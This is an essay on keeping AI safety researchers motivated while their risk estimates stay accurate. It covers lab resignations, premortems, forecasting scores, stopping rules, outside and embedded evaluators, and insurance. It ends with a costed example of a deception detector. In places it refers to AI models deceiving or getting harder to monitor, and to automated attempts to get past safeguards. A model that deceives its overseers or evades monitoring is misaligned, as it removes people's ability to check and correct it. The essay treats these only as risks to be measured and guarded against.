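Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025, resigned in February 2026. His letter warned that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and bioterrorism, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He also wrote that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he had hoped to. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes his complaint that employees constantly face pressure "to set aside what matters most." He could have made that complaint about how people at the company behave even if he thought the technical problem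 was solvable.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on the safety staff, and he feared that AI systems would soon improve themselves (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he says that staff at OpenAI, his previous employer, had not fully grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

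Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor. He left after four months at the company, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so leaving probably cost him a lot of money.

The Anthropic worker who quit doesn't seem to have left because he thought nothing would help. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he called on other staff to rethink their work, which someone who had given up would have little reason to do. Coming to believe that more powerful models are dangerous gives people who help build them a reason to stop, but it gives safety researchers a reason to continue.

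Two of Anthropic's safety researchers said publicly that they shared Coxon's fears, but they stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be. If that is true, worry doesn't reliably drive people out. But Marks was reporting an impression, not survey results, and senior staff may stay for their shares or their influence. Those who coped worst may also have left before they became senior.

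Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized Coxon for not telling people what they should do about the danger. Research on fear appeals suggests that this omission made his warning less effective, but not useless. In July, more than 1,300 lab employees had made a more specific request, signing a letter that called for tools to slow automated AI development. Many worried people were evidently willing to act when they had a specific request to support, although signing a letter takes much less effort than years of research.

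News reports can't show whether pessimists leave more often than others. Suppose a lab has 800 employees who are worried about AI and 200 who aren't, and 10% of each group leave every year. Then 80 of the 100 people who leave will be worried, even though worry didn't affect who left. The imbalance in the news will be larger, because people who leave for a better salary seldom publish a warning. People who leave may also differ from those who stay in other ways, such as their savings, health, job offers or trust in their managers.

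Researchers could survey safety staff every year on how likely they think a catastrophe is and, separately, how much they think their own work can reduce the risk. They could then check which answers predicted exhaustion or resignation. If the research on fear applies to safety staff, their beliefs about their own work should be the better predictor.

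## Ways to keep effort high while estimates stay accurate

People can work hard on a project while knowing its real odds of success, so a lab doesn't need inflated forecasts to motivate its staff. Most of the evidence for techniques that individuals can use comes from students and volunteer forecasters. AI labs have begun to try techniques for whole organizations, such as public goals and outside evaluators, but most of these efforts are less than a year old.

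### Deciding and working at the same time

The research on deliberation and implementation suggests that a lab should be accurate when it makes a decision and hopeful when it carries it out. This advice suits choices that people make only once. For example, someone who has started an exam has little left to decide, so extra confidence can hardly mislead them.

A safety project has no such clean break, because the team must notice if its method is failing and its managers must keep deciding how much the next release can depend on that method.

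People seem to judge more soberly while they are weighing a decision, so a manager reviewing a project could ask whether the lab would start it today, given what it now knows, instead of asking how the project is going. Nobody appears to have tested this in a research lab. It may be safer to use one estimate for every purpose and find other ways to sustain effort.

### Premortems

In a premortem, the people behind a plan imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down reasons why. They then read their reasons aloud while someone records them. The Uncertainty Project advises against objections or discussion at this stage. Afterward, the group sorts the reasons into themes, optionally estimates how likely each is, and chooses which ones need a remedy.

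Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized the premortem, cites a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins's *The premortem* quotes a summary of that paper, according to which imagining that an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%. This overstates the finding, because Mitchell and her colleagues studied people's explanations for imagined events, so there was no real outcome to check the explanations against.

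In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself by having 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

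That pattern could suit a team that needs both caution and energy, but the experiment measured confidence, not whether the plan would have worked. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The rebound could also be premature, because writing down a solution doesn't fix the problem. A lab could check by recording forecasts before and after the premortem and comparing them with the result.

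### Mental contrasting and if-then plans

Gabriele Oettingen, whose experiments linked pleasant daydreams to lower effort, also developed a technique called mental contrasting. A person pictures a goal, then the main obstacle to it, in themselves or their situation. They then add an if-then plan for the obstacle, such as "If the test models arrive late, I will start with last year's."

A 2021 meta-analysis by Wang, Wang and Gai pooled 24 results from about 15,900 people and found that the combination improved goal attainment by 0.34 standard deviations. If outcomes are normally distributed, a person who used it would do better than one who didn't about 59% of the time. Most of the goals were personal, such as health or schoolwork goals, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts through a two-year research project.

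Mental contrasting suits this problem because it ties effort to the odds. In experiments that Oettingen and her colleagues published in 2001, the technique strengthened people's commitment when they expected to succeed and weakened it when they did not. That helps someone drop a hopeless project, but it could also discourage a researcher from trying a method with a 10% chance of working and a very large potential benefit. The researcher's manager would need to explain why those odds are good enough.

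### Scored predictions and calibration training

A team can learn from a forecast only if someone writes it down before the result is known, because people remember their past errors as smaller than they were. The forecast needs a numerical probability, a specific date and a test that an outsider could apply, all of which are missing from "The detector will probably be ready by spring."

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

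expected score = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower scores are better, and only the first term depends on the forecast, so a forecaster does best by giving the true chance. If an event has a 40% chance of happening, a forecast of 40% scores 0.24 on average, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.40.

The formula also shows why a lab shouldn't pay a team according to its score. A team that can influence the result can shrink the second term by making the result certain. For example, a team that forecasts a 0% chance of success and then does nothing gets a perfect score.

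Training can improve forecasts modestly. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, volunteers who took less than an hour of training on base rates and common biases had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained volunteers. For the research team that scored 0.28 on its 20 milestones, a similar improvement would lower the score to about 0.25 or 0.26.

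The tournament's questions were about world politics, and most had answers within months. In an older experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people became better calibrated after one long session of general knowledge questions with feedback, but the skill carried over only partly to other tasks. Researchers who learn to predict next week's experiments may therefore still misjudge how a release will go.

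### Rules for stopping

Before a project starts, the team can write down the result it needs, the date it needs it by, and the name of the person who will decide whether to continue. For example, a team building a deception detector might agree to stop if it catches fewer than half of the planted deceptions by June 1, unless someone outside the team approves an extension. Climbers on high mountains often use a similar rule, agreeing on an hour to turn back wherever they are, because a tired person close to the summit is a poor judge of whether to go on.

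In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people put less additional money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets for it beforehand. The participants had little personal stake in the product, unlike a team that has spent a year on its method. Strictly enforcing such targets can also end good projects that start slowly.

Anthropic's former promise to pause was a stopping rule for a whole company. Its tests were unclear, and its exceptions became broader. As GovAI recounts, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

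*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has defended dropping the promise as necessary for flexibility. I think that is a reasonable argument against rules written years ahead for models nobody has seen, but not against rules for the next six months, since such rules are meant to limit flexibility when people most want it.

Amodei has since proposed a rule with a clearer trigger. In November he called for a legal "speed limit" under which a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). A waiting period is easy to check, although someone still has to decide which models are much stronger. Two weeks is also short for an investigation, given that METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks.

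### Estimates from outside the project

A lab can also have someone with no stake in the project assign the probability in the release estimate, using the team's records and reasons. One reason to do this is that the students in the planning experiments underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

Being outside a project doesn't by itself make a forecaster accurate, as outside experts' forecasts for METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools showed. An outside forecaster also needs a record of scored forecasts and knowledge of how similar projects turned out, and may still miss real progress that the team has seen. If the team says 70% and the outsider says 40%, the lab should find out which step they disagree about before averaging the two estimates.

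### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic applies some of these ideas in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Previous goals*, the company's archive of completed and altered goals, records target dates, results and sometimes how confident the company was at the start.

| Goal | Stated confidence | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | High | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
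| Write a report on data retention | High | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Publish policy proposals | None given | July 1, 2026 | Counted as met by July 8 |
| Plan and cost a high-security research environment | None given | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | "Broadly" met by September 30 |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | None given | September 30, 2026 | Met |
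| Check models against Claude's constitution | High for some parts, moderate for others | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19 |
| Outdo outside testers at getting past safeguards | Moderate | January 1, 2027 | Met October 6, 2026 |

The last goal had a clear test. The company compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human testers had weeks or months.

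The goal about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, was harder to grade. Anthropic met parts of it but wrote that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. If this goal counts as a success, Anthropic met both of the goals with at least some moderate confidence. If it doesn't, Anthropic met one of the two. The record would have been easier to score if Anthropic had stated probabilities and set a fixed test for each part.

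Ten days before the May deadline for the research environment, Anthropic moved the date to September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. That may have been a wise use of their time. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it changed a goal for that reason or because its priorities really changed. Employees can judge this better because all full-time staff receive the unredacted roadmap.

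GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund object that Anthropic chooses the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest it could also commit to minimum staffing or spending for each goal. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company could meet every current commitment and still be almost entirely free to release what it likes. The roadmap can correct Anthropic's forecasts about its own projects, but it doesn't stop a release if a project is late.

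### Outside reviewers

Reviewers can find errors that a company's own staff missed, as METR did in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR also recommended a larger staff survey with more precise answer options.

A review's value depends on its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, readers should trust favorable reviews less when a company can block unfavorable ones, because they can't know how many it blocked.

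Reviews also arrive late. On November 5, METR published its verdict on the models Anthropic had in mid-July, about 16 weeks earlier. If the pace of progress had doubled, the models would have advanced in that time as much as they used to in about 32 weeks.

### Evaluators inside the lab

An evaluator who works inside a lab could raise a concern before a decision is made. Amodei called for such evaluators in September 2026, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made them one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on its risks, because some of it would help attackers or rivals. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company instead lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions.

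Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, which keeps the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its earlier assessment of Anthropic's research, apart from free use of the company's models. Deep access let METR estimate the company's acceleration, which outsiders could not have done. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold, though the timing can't show that the assessment led to the announcement.

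Accenture, a consulting firm, is also placing evaluators at Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out the conflict of interest in Anthropic paying the firm that will evaluate it. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

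Some supporters of embedded evaluations have doubts about how labs will carry them out. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in models, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to test a developer's specific safety claims, which would give them something definite to confirm or refute.

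Working inside a lab could also make evaluators more optimistic. Overconfidence seems to spread within groups, and an evaluator who has lunch with the staff every day may come to feel like part of the group. Rotating evaluators might help, though each new team would have to learn how the lab works.

### Insurers who price the risk

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a danger, so a lab can check its leaders' risk estimates against the insurer's price. Suppose a lab wants $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe. If its leaders put the yearly chance at 0.1%, they will consider $10 million a fair premium. An insurer that puts the chance at 0.5% needs at least $50 million. The leaders then have to pay the higher premium, explain why the insurer is wrong, or add safeguards that lower the price.

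Trout, who argues that the boldest developer probably underestimates the danger, lists other tools that insurers have. They can monitor a customer, make it bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover it until it adopts better practices. But an insured customer has less reason to be careful. Critics also point to insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

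Insurance has done little about frontier AI catastrophes so far, because policies typically exclude such risks. Trout doubts that the market will provide this coverage by itself and favors a law requiring the major labs to buy it from one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A mutual would give each lab a reason to watch the others. But if all the labs are too optimistic, the mutual may be as well, and it would have no past claims to check its estimates against.

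### A safety method with a 40% chance

Suppose a safety team is building a detector for deception, and forecasters outside the team give it a 40% chance of being ready before the next model's release in 26 weeks. "Ready" means it catches at least 90% of planted deceptions in the full-size model, in a test run by someone outside the team.

The leader has to decide whether to prepare a fallback, which would be a restricted release to a few customers under close human review. Preparing it costs $5 million, and using it would cost another $10 million in lost sales. Without a fallback, a late detector would delay the model, which would cost $30 million. These figures are invented.

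| | Cost if detector is ready | Cost if it is not | Average at 40% | Average at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $0 | $30 million | $18 million | $6 million |
| Fallback | $5 million | $15 million | $11 million | $7 million |

At a 40% chance of success, the fallback saves $7 million on average. The two plans cost the same at 75%, so a leader who believed 80% would skip the fallback. The table leaves out harm to outsiders, which could be largest if a leader with no fallback released the model anyway to avoid the delay. The leader should therefore commit in writing now that, without the detector, the model will be released in restricted form or not at all. The restricted version also needs its own safety assessment, and if it fails, the only remaining option is to delay.

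The safety team can put full effort into the detector without believing that its chance of success is above 40%. Finishing it would cost $8 million. Success would be worth $40 million, with $10 million from avoiding the restricted release and $30 million from using the detector on later models. The average return is 0.4 × $40 million, or $16 million, which is twice the cost.

A fallback might still weaken the team's drive. In experiments that Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman published in 2016, people who thought through a backup plan did worse at a task, apparently because they wanted success less. The leader could have other staff prepare the fallback, so the safety team spends its time on the detector. The team's bonuses should not depend on the release date.

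After eight weeks and $3 million, the team tries the detector on a small model. Suppose a detector that is going to be ready has a 90% chance of passing this test, and one that isn't has a 40% chance. A pass raises the chance of being ready to

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 60%

and a failure lowers it to 10%. Even after a pass, the chance is below 75%, so the leader keeps the fallback. After a failure, the remaining $5 million of work would return only $4 million on average, so the team should stop trying to make this release. It could still propose a slower project for a later model, with a new estimate. The team should agree to this rule before the test, because afterward it will be easy to find something unusual to blame.

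The security team should plan as if the detector will not exist. The detector has a 40% chance of being ready by the release, and even then it may miss one deception in ten, so the chance that it catches any given deception is only 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. The team also has to be ready before the release, because staff will start using the model inside the company weeks earlier, and thieves can target its weights as soon as training produces them. The detector is less than 40% likely to be ready by then, so before anyone runs the model, the team needs to check that test environments are sealed and limit what the model can reach.
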